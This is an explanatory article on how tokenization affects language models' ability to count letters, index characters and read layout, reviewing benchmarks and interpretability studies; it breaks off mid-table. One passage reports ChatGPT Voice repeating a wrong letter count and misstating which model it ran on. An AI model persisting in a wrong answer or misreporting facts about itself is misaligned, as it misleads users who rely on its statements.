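# Counting letters, tracking line length and reading text layout when language models see tokens instead of characters

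## What does a language model receive instead of letters?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It processes text as tokens, which are usually words or fragments of words, each represented inside the system by an integer. Given a passage, the model computes a score for every token that could come next, a sampling rule picks one, and the process repeats with the longer passage. Using tokens is harmless for most purposes, because the meaning of a sentence hardly depends on how many letters its words have. But a few tasks do depend on individual characters. The best known is counting the r's in "strawberry", which Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, recalls that models until recently answered wrongly and with full confidence. Others are breaking lines at a fixed width, finding a character's offset in a string, and reading ASCII art, which is pictures made of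 keyboard characters. A short program can count letters or find an offset at once, but a language model's difficulty begins with its input, which consists of integers standing for tokens instead of letters.

### Cutting text into tokens

Before the network runs, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with an integer. It uses an encoding, which is a vocabulary of tokens and the rules for applying it. *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, OpenAI's guide to its tokenizer, gives the example "tiktoken is great!". One of OpenAI's encodings splits these 18 characters into "t", "ikt", "oken", " is", " great" and "!", which become the integers 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212 and 0. A space usually goes in the same token as the start of the next word. In English, one token covers about four characters, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*.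 *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) gives about 4.57 bytes per token for the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3, and a byte is roughly one English letter.

Subword tokenization cuts text into units that are mostly longer than a character and often shorter than a word. It spread from machine translation. Neural translation systems of the mid-2010s typically had a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 words, with no entry for an unfamiliar name or a new German compound. Using single characters would have covered every word but made sequences much longer. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted byte-pair encoding, a compression algorithm from 1994, to cover unfamiliar words with shorter sequences than characters would require.

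The algorithm starts with each word as a row of characters plus a mark for the end of the word. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols, merges the most frequent pair into one new symbol wherever it occurs, and repeats. The published example uses a dictionary containing "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". If each word counts once, no pair occurs more than twice and several tie, so the order of merges is partly arbitrary. In the example, the first merge joins "r" to the end mark, the second makes "lo", the third makes "low", and the fourth makes "er" with the end mark attached. These four merges expand the vocabulary from 11 symbols (ten letters and the end mark) to 15. To tokenize "lower", which is not in the dictionary, the tokenizer splits it into letters, applies the merges in the same order, and ends with two tokens, "low" and "er".

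Current tokenizers run the same loop over large corpora, starting from bytes or characters, and typically stop at a vocabulary of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to Barolo. Frequent strings become tokens, so common words stay whole while rare ones are split into fragments, not necessarily between syllables. A larger vocabulary also splits the same text into fewer tokens, as Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, so each integer represents more letters on average.

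One word can therefore reach the network in many forms. *What do tokens know about their characters* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022) gives the example of "signature", which is a single token with a leading space but becomes "sign" and "ature" without the space, and "SIGN" and "ATURE" in capitals. Tokenizers also differ from one another. According to *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026), "RUNNING" is one token for Google's Gemma 2, two for Llama 3 ("RUN" and "NING") and three for Mistral ("R", "UN" and "NING"). Even a fragment that several encodings share can have a different number in each. The "ism" at the end of "antidisestablishmentarianism" is 1042 in OpenAI's encoding for GPT-3, 2191 in the one for GPT-4 and 2367 in the one for GPT-4o.

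### From integers to vectors

*How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024), a post on Legoktm's blog, shows that GPT-4's tokenizer breaks the lower-case word "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", with the integers 496, 675 and 15717. These integers are labels, and their size has no meaning. The network uses each one only to look up a row in a table. The row is the token's embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers adjusted during training, and tokens that occur in similar contexts get similar embeddings. The network therefore receives three vectors for this ten-letter word.

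Most current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings of neural networks, describe this architecture as a shared channel that successive layers read from and add to. The channel is the residual stream: a running vector at each token position, which starts out as the embedding. Each layer then makes two additions to it. Its attention heads copy transformed information from earlier token positions to the current one. For every position a head computes a set of weights that sum to one, and it mixes the information from the other positions in those proportions. The layer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position independently of the rest. If h is the residual stream before a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling, the layer computes

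h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes on h″. Since every step is an addition, the final vector equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs along the way, which lets researchers ask what each of them contributed. The vector at the last token of the prompt, the answer position, yields the scores for the first token of the answer. If a model is to reply at once with the number of r's in "strawberry", that number has to reach this one vector.

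To find out what such vectors contain, researchers train probes. A probe is a small classifier or regression that takes an internal vector and outputs a property, such as the number of r's in a word. A successful probe shows that the vector contains information about the property, but not that the network uses it, as Barez and colleagues stress. A feature is a direction in the internal vectors that is active for a recognisable property of the text. Earlier researchers looked for such properties in single neurons. They found neurons that tracked line length in older recurrent networks, but individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Sparse dictionary learning addresses this problem by rewriting each vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned list.

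Establishing a causal claim requires an intervention. In ablation, the experimenter removes a component or a set of directions and measures what the model loses. *MURANO* (2026), a software tool for such experiments, defines activation patching as taking an internal vector from a run on one input, inserting it at the corresponding place in a run on another, and measuring how the output changes. Suppose the model counts the r's in "strawberry" in one run and in a word with a single r in the other. If moving a vector from the first run to the second changes the answer from 1 to 3, the vector carried information that the answer depends on.

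### What the integers hide

Merging letters into tokens discards no information. OpenAI describes byte-pair encoding as "reversible and lossless", and the six integers for "tiktoken is great!" decode to exactly that string. Some tokenizers normalise the text first and may lose a distinction in that step. Writers on the subject often say that tokenization destroys the letters, which is wrong if taken literally. *StringLLM* (2024), a study of how models process strings, similarly states that models lose character-level details when a tokenizer has cut up the input.

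The table that pairs 15717 with b-e-r-r-y belongs to the tokenizer, and the network never uses it. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) divides the production of an answer into separate stores, with the tokenizer's vocabulary in one and the network's parameters in another. The integers a model receives completely determine the letters but don't show them, so the model has to learn the spelling of each token from its training text, which models do to a considerable extent.

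For a network that has learned the spellings, exact counting reduces to addition. Boman states this as a proposition. Write #ₐ(s) for the number of times the character a occurs in the string s. If a text consists of the tokens z₁, z₂, …, zₙ joined end to end, then

#ₐ(z₁z₂…zₙ) = #ₐ(z₁) + #ₐ(z₂) + … + #ₐ(zₙ).

The proposition holds because every occurrence of the character lies inside exactly one token, so the sum counts each occurrence once. In "Str" + "aw" + "berry", the counts of r are 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. The lower-case version gives the same counts, and a tokenizer that splits the word elsewhere gives different counts with the same total. Boman restricts the proposition to ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. Outside that set it can fail, because a single character may be split across two tokens. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 encoding splits the first character of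 the Japanese for "happy birthday" into two tokens, neither of which contains the whole character.

Other questions about letters can't be answered by adding up the answers for each token. "Str" has three different letters, "aw" has two and "berry" has four, which makes nine, but "strawberry" has only eight because r appears in two of the tokens. The pair "wb" appears in the word but not in any of its tokens.

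Because the vocabulary is finite, a table can hold the letter counts for every token. With 26 letters and the 128,000 tokens of Llama 3, it would have about 3.3 million entries, most of them zero, which is little for a network with billions of parameters. The attention heads have to add up the counts. A head's weights sum to one, so a head that weights the three tokens of "strawberry" equally outputs the average of their "r" counts (1, 0 and 2), which is 1. The network still has to multiply this by the number of tokens or reach the total another way. Despite this extra step, a transformer can in principle represent exact letter counting, at least for words of ordinary length.

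Whether a trained model does so has to be tested, and Boman therefore treats an architecture's capacity separately from a model's behaviour. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, suggest that a model may fail to register that "berry" has two r's, or may have the right number for each token but fail to add them. They also suggest that a model may tend to answer 0 or 1 because most letters occur in a word once or not at all.

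### Three kinds of task

Tasks also differ in what a network must learn about each token and what it must combine across tokens. *CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026), a large set of test questions about letters within words, distinguishes counting from indexing. A counting question asks how often "s" appears in "mississippi". The proposition covers this case, because the network needs the letters of each token, with repeats, and a sum. An indexing question asks for the position of the first "e" in "cheese" or the last "n" in "cinnamon", starting from 0. Here the network also needs the order of the letters inside the token and the lengths of all the tokens before it. The "e" of "strawberry" comes after "str" and "aw", which are 3 + 2 = 5 characters long, and has one letter before it within "berry", so its index is 6.

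Position within a line depends only on the length of the tokens, not their spelling. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, defines the line character count as the number of characters since the last newline, including those of the current token. One of its examples is the Gettysburg Address with a line width, or maximum line length, of 40 characters. The first line reads "Four score and seven years ago our". If every word forms one token together with its leading space, the token lengths are 4, 6, 4, 6, 6, 4 and 4, which add up to 34 and leave 6 characters. The next word, "fathers", needs 8 with its space, so the line has to end. To predict this break, a model needs not only the character count but also the line width, which it must infer from where earlier lines broke, and the length of the next word, which is not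 yet in the text.

Reading two-dimensional layout, as in tables and ASCII art, is the most demanding of these tasks. A person can see which number is under which heading, but a sequence of tokens has no vertical dimension. A character's row is the number of newlines before it, and its column is its position in the line. To find the character directly above, a network has to work out that column, find the token that covers the same column in the previous line, and identify the right character within that token. Counting tokens doesn't give the column, because tokens vary in length. In GPT-4's encoding, "tiktoken is great!" and "antidisestablishmentarianism" are both six tokens, but the first is 18 characters long and the second is 28, so their sixth tokens would end ten columns apart if one were placed above the other. The network must therefore have learned each token's length and the exact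 order of its characters, including spaces and punctuation. It also has to keep a running sum of these lengths for every line and match the sums between lines, and an error early in a row shifts everything to its right.

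## How often do models get questions about letters wrong, and is tokenization to blame?

On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official X account announced that the chatbot could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". Users then tried "cranberry", which also has three. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s* (2026), one user posted a reply in which ChatGPT found only one r, and the site's own test with GPT-5.5 gave three for "strawberry" but two for "cranberry". The article's author suspects that OpenAI hard-coded the answer for specific words, but this is a guess, and extra training on the "strawberry" question would produce the same pattern. In January, Rabe, Clymo and Dong had observed in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) that many models had improved on the standard "strawberry" prompt, but recent ones still made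 mistakes on small variants.

In May, AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of Google's search results, counted two p's in "Google". PC Gamer's *'There are two 'P's in the word Google'* reproduced the answer in two browsers, though it later disappeared from one. AI Overviews also counted one r in "enigmatic", then spelled the word correctly, without an r. Divya (2026), in *Google’s AI may be smart enough to write code, but spelling?*, lists other answers users had shared, including two m's in "Gemini" and one o in "Gmail". Google replied that "counting within words had been a known challenge for LLMs" and that it was working on a fix.

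Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a September video in which ChatGPT's Voice mode counted three e's in "seventeen", which has four, then spelled the word aloud letter by letter and repeated that there were three. It also said its underlying model was GPT-6. An OpenAI employee corrected this, saying that Voice still ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can delegate questions to a stronger one but had not done so in the video.

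In the "enigmatic" answer, the model gave the count before the spelling, so the spelling could not have helped. With "seventeen", the letters were already in the conversation and the count was still wrong, so tokenization hiding the letters can't be the whole explanation. The model may have repeated its earlier answer, "three", which was also in the conversation. These cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, because people post the failures and not the correct answers.

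### Scores on large question sets

CharBench, a question set by Uzan and Pinter, measures how often older models get questions about letters wrong. They drew 175,000 strings from a general text collection, with equal numbers of each length from 4 to 10 characters. The four tasks are counting one letter, counting the different letters, and finding the index of a letter's first or last occurrence. A line of Python computes each correct answer. Uzan and Pinter instructed the models to reply with only the number, which prevents them from spelling the word first, and always selected the highest-scoring token.

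The seven models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores, in percent, are history:

| Model | Letter count | Different letters | First index | Last index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5 | 47.3 | 42.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 79.1 | 52.1 | 29.0 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5 | 57.3 | 57.9 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.2 | 44.8 | 54.2 | 41.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.9 | 43.1 | 34.1 | 20.7 |
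| Mistral-7B | 71.7 | 30.6 | 20.8 | 15.9 |
| Average | 77.3 | 48.0 | 43.6 | 32.4 |

Counting letters, the question that became famous, is the easiest of the four by a wide margin. On average, these models miscounted a letter in more than a fifth of strings, but gave the wrong position for a letter's last occurrence in two thirds. Model size helped less than one might expect. Mistral-7B, which has a tenth of the parameters of Llama-3.3-70B, beat it at letter counting by ten points.

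The 77.3% probably overstates the models' ability to count, because most letters in a word occur only once and "1" is therefore a good guess. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports that a word's length and its set of letters, without any information about repeats, are enough to predict the right count for 67.6% of its own counting questions. On a redesigned set, that figure drops to 40.4%. CharBench uses other words, so neither figure carries over exactly, but they make a score in the seventies less impressive.

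Models score much lower on letter counts when guesses are less likely to be right. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) covers versions of LLaMA-3.2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 on questions where random answers would be right 33% of the time, and the models scored close to that. The Gemma and Qwen versions answered "1" to nearly everything, while the LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts. A model that wrongly answers "1" may still have the right count internally. A model's error rate depends heavily on how many of the questions have the answer 1, so a published percentage means little without that information.

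Searches up to early December 2026 found no letter-counting scores for the strongest models of late 2026. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) has the closest comparison, which tests GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on the digits of numbers instead of the letters of words. Gemini was best at counting digits and giving a number's length, while Claude accurately compared much longer decimals than the other two could. The paper attributes such differences to the tokenizers, which split numbers differently. That is plausible, but the models also differ in training data, size and much else, and comparing finished models can't separate the tokenizers' effects from those of the other differences.

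There is better evidence for mid-sized models in *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They include OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Google's Gemma4-31B and several of Alibaba's Qwen models. SyntaxBench doesn't update CharBench's 77.3% because its counting task is to give the length of a string, not to count a particular letter. With four worked examples in the prompt, the five models that ran in thinking mode, where a model writes out its reasoning before answering, gave the right length for 96.2% to 100% of 400 strings. They scored 99.0% to 99.9% on whether a string contains a given letter, so mid-sized models now seldom make mistakes like finding a p in "Google" under test conditions.

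Model size affected accuracy more here than in CharBench. Within the Qwen3.5 family, which ran without thinking, accuracy on string length rose from 69.8% at 2 billion parameters to 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion. But a high score on one character task was a poor predictor of a high score on another. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. GPT-OSS-20B got it right 89.0% of the time, and no other configuration exceeded 43.0%.

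### Written-out reasoning and long documents

Written-out reasoning should help with such tasks, since spelling a word letter by letter puts its characters into separate tokens. Larni and colleagues found mixed effects. Their cleanest comparison tested Qwen3.6-27B with and without written-out reasoning ("thinking") on palindromes, strings that read the same backwards. Without examples in the prompt, thinking raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%. With four examples, it lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 88.6%. Nearly all of that drop came from true palindromes, of which the model recognised 90.8% without thinking and 77.3% with it. It still rejected almost every string that was not a palindrome. On string length, thinking improved the same model's accuracy from 98.0% to 100%. Thinking therefore hurt this model only on palindromes with four examples in the prompt, which gives no reason to expect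 it to hurt counting.

Gemma4-31B scored the same on string length with thinking mode on and off, which Larni and colleagues interpret to mean that reasoning added nothing. But their cost table lists zero thinking tokens for Gemma in thinking mode, so the model may never have reasoned. The table also lists zeros for GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, so the problem may instead be a logging error.

DeepSeek-R1-32B's score on string length appears to rise from about 80% to 96.2% with thinking on. But the model still reasoned in the "non-thinking" setting, which only switched off the accounting of that reasoning. In that setting, the scoring program also failed to extract a valid answer from 38% of the model's replies across the six tasks and marked them wrong. The gain may therefore come more from the format of the replies than from reasoning.

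Every model did very poorly in both modes on one task, which was to return exactly the characters between two given character offsets in a text of 200 to 500 words. The English texts are Wikipedia excerpts averaging 2,128 characters. GPT-OSS-20B had the best score with four examples, 6.75% (27 correct answers out of 400), and did slightly better without examples, at 7.4%. No other configuration with complete results scored above 0.5%. The program couldn't parse about a fifth of GPT-OSS's replies, but even among the valid ones fewer than 9% were right. Qwen3.5 scored 0.5% at both 9 and 27 billion parameters, so the larger size didn't help.

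Small errors that accumulate over many tokens may explain why models that measure single words so well fail here. At four characters per token, offset 1,000 lies about 250 tokens into the text. If a model adds up token lengths and has a 99% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, the chance that all 250 are right is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. Real errors can cancel out and a network need not work this way, so the agreement with the best score is a coincidence, but the calculation shows how quickly a small error rate per token makes an exact position unlikely. The scoring is also strict, since a substring that begins one character late counts as wrong, just as a wild guess does.

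### The dispute over tokenization as the cause

News reports usually blame tokenization for these errors. The more defensible version of this claim is that tokenization hides the letters, so models have imperfect information about them and make mistakes. PC Gamer quotes a stronger version from Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, who told TechCrunch that a model has an encoding for the word "the" but "does not know about 'T' 'H' 'E'". Taken literally, this is wrong, because a model with no information about the letters in its tokens could not correctly decide 99% of the time whether a word contains a given letter.

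By 2025, researchers disagreed about how much tokenization matters. Uzan and Pinter list Zhang, Cao and You (2024), Shin and Kaneko (2024) and the StringLLM study among those that consider it crucial, and Fu and colleagues (2024) and Xu and Ma (2025) among those that consider it insignificant. According to Rabe and colleagues' summary, Shin and Kaneko found that models did worse than people on spelling tasks. But people differ from language models in many ways besides tokens, so the gap doesn't show that tokenization is the cause. Fu and colleagues found no relation between a model's difficulties with a word and the word's frequency in the training data. That is evidence against the idea that models fail on words that are rare in their training data, but it leaves open whether the way a word splits into tokens makes a difference.

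Zhang, Cao and You tested the effect of tokenization more directly by inserting special characters into words to force the tokenizer to separate the letters. Xu and Ma used the same method but reached a conflicting conclusion about how much tokenization matters. Uzan and Pinter object that the inserted characters also make the input longer and unlike anything in the training text, so a change in accuracy, or the lack of one, has more than one possible explanation.

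CharBench was their alternative: leave the words alone and look for properties that go together with wrong answers. For each model they scored every answer as 1 or 0 and computed its correlation with properties of the word and its tokens. A correlation of −1 or +1 would mean a perfect linear relation, and 0 none. A negative value means that accuracy falls as the property grows. The averages over the seven models are:

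| Property | Letter count | Different letters | First index | Last index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | −0.21 | −0.38 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Correct answer | −0.31 | −0.23 | −0.31 | +0.07 |
| Number of tokens | −0.05 | −0.14 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Characters per token | −0.14 | −0.22 | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| Length of the token with the letter | – | – | −0.23 | −0.15 |

In letter counting, the number of tokens accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation in correctness, compared with about 9% for the true letter count. Words that repeat the letter many times are harder, and Uzan and Pinter also found that models tend to count too low. Both patterns would be expected if models fell back on small numbers when unsure.

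The pattern of errors is also evidence against tokenization as the cause of miscounting. Uzan and Pinter found negligible overlap between the letter-counting errors of different models, even though GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini share a tokenizer, as do the two Llama models. If certain splits made a word uncountable, models that share a tokenizer should fail on the same questions. On questions about a letter's last index, the overlap was substantial for most models, which suggests that some positions are hard for nearly all of them.

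Still, a correlation near zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because longer words tend to have more tokens. Length lowers accuracy. If extra tokens at a given length raised it, by leaving fewer letters inside each token, the two effects would partly cancel. Statisticians separate them with a partial correlation. Write c for correctness, t for the number of tokens and l for word length. The correlation between c and t with length held fixed is

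r(c,t | l) = (r_ct − r_cl · r_tl) / √((1 − r_cl²)(1 − r_tl²)).

CharBench reports r_ct = −0.05 and r_cl = −0.21, but not r_tl, the correlation between tokens and length. If r_tl were 0.5, the correlation between correctness and token count at a fixed length would be about +0.07, so words with more tokens would be slightly easier than equally long words with fewer. Sampling every length equally often, as Uzan and Pinter did, doesn't separate the effect of token count from that of length, since long words still have more tokens than short ones. The results support only the modest claim that the number of tokens has at most a small effect on letter counting, and the average doesn't settle the direction of that effect.

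SyntaxBench at first seems to contradict even this. Larni and colleagues sorted their English words by number of tokens and measured how often models gave the correct length without examples in the prompt. Accuracy fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens in non-thinking mode, and from 100% to 75% in thinking mode. They conclude that tokenization strongly affects accuracy.

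The two benchmarks ask for different counts, however. The answer to a letter-counting question is usually small, whatever the word's length. In SyntaxBench the answer is the word's length, so the two strongest predictors of counting errors in CharBench, length and the correct answer, are the same number, which rises with the number of tokens. CharBench also stops at words of 10 characters, while SyntaxBench draws on a list of 236,736 English words that includes longer ones such as "osphresiology". Larni and colleagues don't report accuracy by token count for words of equal length, so the fall from 97.7% to 46.2% may be largely an effect of long words. The 97.7% figure also comes from only 44 items, 43 of them correct.

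Those 43 items are also evidence against the idea that hidden letters are enough to cause errors. Each word, such as "terminal", is a single token that hides all its letters, so models should have done worst on these words, but they did best. Many are presumably short and common, and a model can learn the length of a common token. Larni and colleagues point out that nearly every one-character error in an English word involves tokens of several characters. Gemma4-31B, for example, gave 14 as the length of "osphresiology", which has 13 letters and splits into "osph", "res" and "iology". But most English tokens have several characters, including those in the words that models measured correctly, so the observation doesn't identify the cause.

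In a better test from SyntaxBench, Larni and colleagues generated a random string of the same length for every English word, using the letters a to z. The random strings break into shorter tokens, averaging 1.89 characters against 3.17 for the English words. Models should do worse on the random strings if unfamiliar text is the obstacle, and worse on the English words if long tokens are. When given four examples, models measured the random strings more accurately in nine of the eleven configurations. Qwen3.5-9B had the widest gap, with 97.0% on random strings and 79.0% on English words. Qwen3.6-27B in thinking mode was perfect on both, and only the smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, did better on English words (75.5% against 64.0%).

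Across all six tasks, only 25 of 197 comparisons between English and random input showed a clear difference after correction for the number of tests, but random input was easier in 23 of those 25. Random strings have more tokens than English input of the same length, so they should have been harder if token count itself lowered accuracy. This is strong evidence that the decline across English words comes from their length or the difficulty of their particular fragments, rather than the number of tokens.

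Larni and colleagues add that models do better on random strings than on English words at every token count that both groups share. But this comparison no longer matches the strings by length. At the average rates, six tokens cover about 19 letters of English and only 11 of a random string, so the random strings in each group are generally shorter, and shorter strings are easier anyway. Only the comparison at equal length supports their conclusion, and even there the strings differ in more than their tokens. A model may handle random strings differently because they aren't words.

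Long tokens most clearly reduce accuracy when a question asks about a letter's position. For GPT-4o, the best model in CharBench, the length of the token containing the letter predicted errors on these indexing questions better than any other property. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.25 for a letter's first occurrence and −0.26 for its last, compared with −0.14 and −0.18 for word length, so long words alone don't explain the effect. This pattern would be expected if models encode the order of a token's letters less reliably than which letters it contains. Uzan and Pinter extend the finding to indexing as a whole, but their results support that less well, because token length was the strongest predictor in only 4 of the 14 model-task pairs. Weaker models seem to have been guessing. DeepSeek-V3 did much worse on first occurrences that came later in the word (−0.54), while GPT-3.5-turbo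 did better on last occurrences closer to the end (+0.47), as would happen if it usually answered with a high number.

This evidence doesn't support calling tokenization either "crucial" or "insignificant" for character tasks in general. The number of tokens in a word is a poor predictor of whether a model will miscount its letters, which partly supports Fu and colleagues and Xu and Ma. Tokens do matter for some character tasks, as Zhang, Cao and You, and Shin and Kaneko argue, and the evidence is strongest for string length and indexing. The correlations can't show how much of the letter-counting error tokenization causes, because every word in CharBench reached the models as tokens. If tokenization made all words harder by the same amount, comparing those words wouldn't reveal it.

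Rabe and colleagues tested whether missing spelling information causes letter errors by training pairs of small models on identical data in the same order. Both models in each pair used the same tokenizer, but one also had the spelling of every token mixed into its embedding. In the largest pair, with a nominal 816 million parameters, adding the spelling raised accuracy from 12.6% to 27.4% on counting letters and from 10.3% to 16.2% on naming the letter at a given position. Missing spelling was therefore one cause of the errors, at least in models of this size. But the model given the spelling still miscounted nearly three times out of four, and neither model could write a word backwards even once in 100 attempts. Models that read single bytes instead of subword tokens provide a more drastic test.

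## How does a model know the spelling of its tokens?

The network never uses the tokenizer's table, so a model must learn how its tokens are spelled during training. The obvious place to look for this knowledge is the embedding, because a token's spelling is the same in every context and the embedding is the only vector in the network that depends on the token alone.

### Letters in the embedding

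Two studies of older models found a good deal of spelling information in token embeddings. In *What do tokens know about their characters*, Kaushal and Mahowald trained 26 probes, one for each letter, to decide from a token's embedding whether the token contained that letter. Half of the tokens did, so guessing gives a score of about 50, and probes trained on random vectors scored about that. Kaushal and Mahowald also kept all forms of a word together in either the training set or the test set, so that no probe could get "walked" right just because it had seen "walk" in training.

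GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had the highest reported F1 score, 93.7. F1 combines the share of a letter's occurrences that a probe finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. The figure is probably too high. Sato and Sasano (2026) point out in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* that it matches the detailed results only for the letter z. In those results, the vowels a, e, o and u score between 83 and 86, and rare letters such as j and q score just over 93, so the average for the whole alphabet should be below 93.7.

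The probe results also count against two simple explanations of how models learn spelling. The GPT-J probes detected 95.2% of letters in first position and 94.5% in second, and they still beat chance ten letters into a token. The many alphabetical lists in training text can't fully explain this, because they could teach a model only the first letters of words. Frequent tokens were also, if anything, slightly harder for the probes than rare ones, which we would not expect if models learned spelling only from text that spells out common words, as in "t h e".

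Spelling a whole token is much harder than detecting a letter. In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) trained a probe to write out a token's letters in order from its embedding. After training on 32,000 tokens, it spelled 31.8% of unseen tokens perfectly for RoBERTa-Large and 32.9% for GPT2-Medium, two models with about 350 million parameters. When given random vectors, it spelled none correctly. Some of its success came from related words, since "dogs" is easy for a probe that has learned "dog". When Itzhak and Levy removed the 20 tokens most similar to each test token from the training set, along with other forms of the same word, the scores fell to 17.7% for RoBERTa-Large and 16.5% for GPT2-Medium.

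*Linear encoding of character level information in GPT-J*, a post by MW and JB on the forum LessWrong, tested whether GPT-J uses the letter information in its embeddings. The researchers found a direction in the embeddings for each possible first letter. For about 1,000 tokens, they reversed the embedding's component along the direction for the token's own first letter, then asked GPT-J what the token began with. It was wrong for 25.2% of them, compared with about 3% normally. In 91% of these errors it named another letter of the same token, most often the second, which random damage to the embedding would be unlikely to produce. GPT-J therefore uses these directions, but it must also have other information, because it still got three quarters of the tokens right.

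### From the embedding to a written spelling

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, traced letter information further into the network. They asked four models with about 7 billion parameters each to spell single tokens of at least five lower-case letters, including fragments such as "libert". Given three worked examples, Meta's LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens correctly, and the weakest model, Amber, spelled 58.86%. All four got the first letter right more than 94% of the time but did worse at later positions.

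To see how much of this comes from the embedding, Hiraoka and Inui trained a separate probe for each letter position from 1 to 5. The probe for position N takes a token's embedding and predicts which of 26 letters comes N-th. They trained each probe on 90% of the tokens and tested it on the other 10%. In the three models with large vocabularies, the probes identified the first letter with more than 80% accuracy. Their accuracy fell with each later position, and it fell faster than the models' own spelling accuracy. Amber's embeddings contained much less information, even about the first letter. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that embeddings don't fully encode a token's letters, particularly beyond the first.

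However, the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a model writing the fifth letter of "language" has already written l, a, n and g, which leave few possibilities, while the probe for the fifth letter doesn't have the earlier letters. This may also be why embeddings don't contain every letter in an easily readable form, since a model that spells one letter at a time only needs enough information to choose the next one. How much is missing also depends on the measure. *Character Information in Language Models* finds that the embedding already contains about 70% of the letter information that probes can read from a word's own tokens.

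The remaining letters become readable in higher layers. For each layer, Hiraoka and Inui trained a probe to predict the next letter from the vector at the position just before it. For the third letter of "token", for example, they gave the model "t o" and used the vector at the "o". In most of the models, the probes' accuracy was fair in the early layers, dipped, and then rose sharply at a layer the researchers call the breakthrough. This layer is about 45% of the way up in LLaMA3-8B and later in Gemma-7B. By the last layers, the probes matched the models' own spelling.

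In three of the four models, the breakthrough fell in the layer whose attention heads gave the most weight to the token being spelled. This suggests that heads at this depth copy spelling information from the token to the position where the next letter has to appear, but the match is only a correlation. The probes' late success is also unsurprising, because they read the position from which the model is about to write the letter. They can't distinguish a layer that works out the letter from one that receives it.

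Hiraoka and Inui found some causal evidence by removing neurons from LLaMA3-8B. The model lost little accuracy without the 100 neurons that most influenced the first or second letter, but lost more without those for the third or a later letter. This is consistent with the embedding supplying most of what the model needs at the start of a word and later layers contributing more to the letters that follow.

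### Learning letters from the order of tokens

Sato and Sasano trained small models, changing either the text or the tokenizer, to find out how embeddings come to contain information about letters. Their main model, built with the open-source program nanoGPT, has 12 layers and was trained on about 13 billion tokens of English web text.

Sato and Sasano used the same kind of letter probe as Kaushal and Mahowald but corrected for token length. Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, and embeddings contain information about length, so a probe can beat chance just by predicting that long tokens contain the letter. They therefore matched the lengths of the tokens with and without the letter. With chance at 50%, the correction lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 84.0% for GPT-J, from 79.4% to 75.5% for GPT-2 and from 69.6% to 66.7% for their own nanoGPT model.

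One way to interpret these scores is to suppose that a probe can read the answer for a share p of the tokens and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

a = p + (1 − p)/2, so p = 2a − 1.

On this assumption, the probe can read the answer for 68% of tokens in GPT-J, 51% in GPT-2 and 33% in the nanoGPT model. Real probes are not all-or-nothing, but the conversion shows how far 66.7% is from full knowledge of the letters.

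Sato and Sasano then trained the nanoGPT model on two altered versions of the text. In one, a fixed random string replaced each vocabulary item, so that "she" became "wij" everywhere. This keeps the grammar but breaks the link between a word's letters and its meaning. In the other, they scrambled the text by replacing every letter at random each time it occurred, so that two occurrences of "she" became "xwe" and "dmj". They trained each version both with byte-pair encoding and with whole words as tokens. The probes' accuracies, in percent, were:

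| Training text | Byte-pair encoding | Whole words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 66.7 | 61.2 |
| Fixed random strings | 53.8 | 50.0 |
| Scrambled letters | 58.2 | 50.0 |

The 58.2% result is surprising because scrambled letters follow no pattern. When the tokens were whole words, the probes scored at chance, as expected. They did better with byte-pair encoding, so the tokenizer must have introduced some information about letters.

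It does so through the order of its merges, which determines where a string splits. Sato and Sasano's example is "abcd" after a space, with the space written here as "·":

| Step | "bc" has priority over "cd" | "cd" has priority over "bc" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | · a b c d | · a b c d |
| Merge the space with "a" | ·a b c d | ·a b c d |
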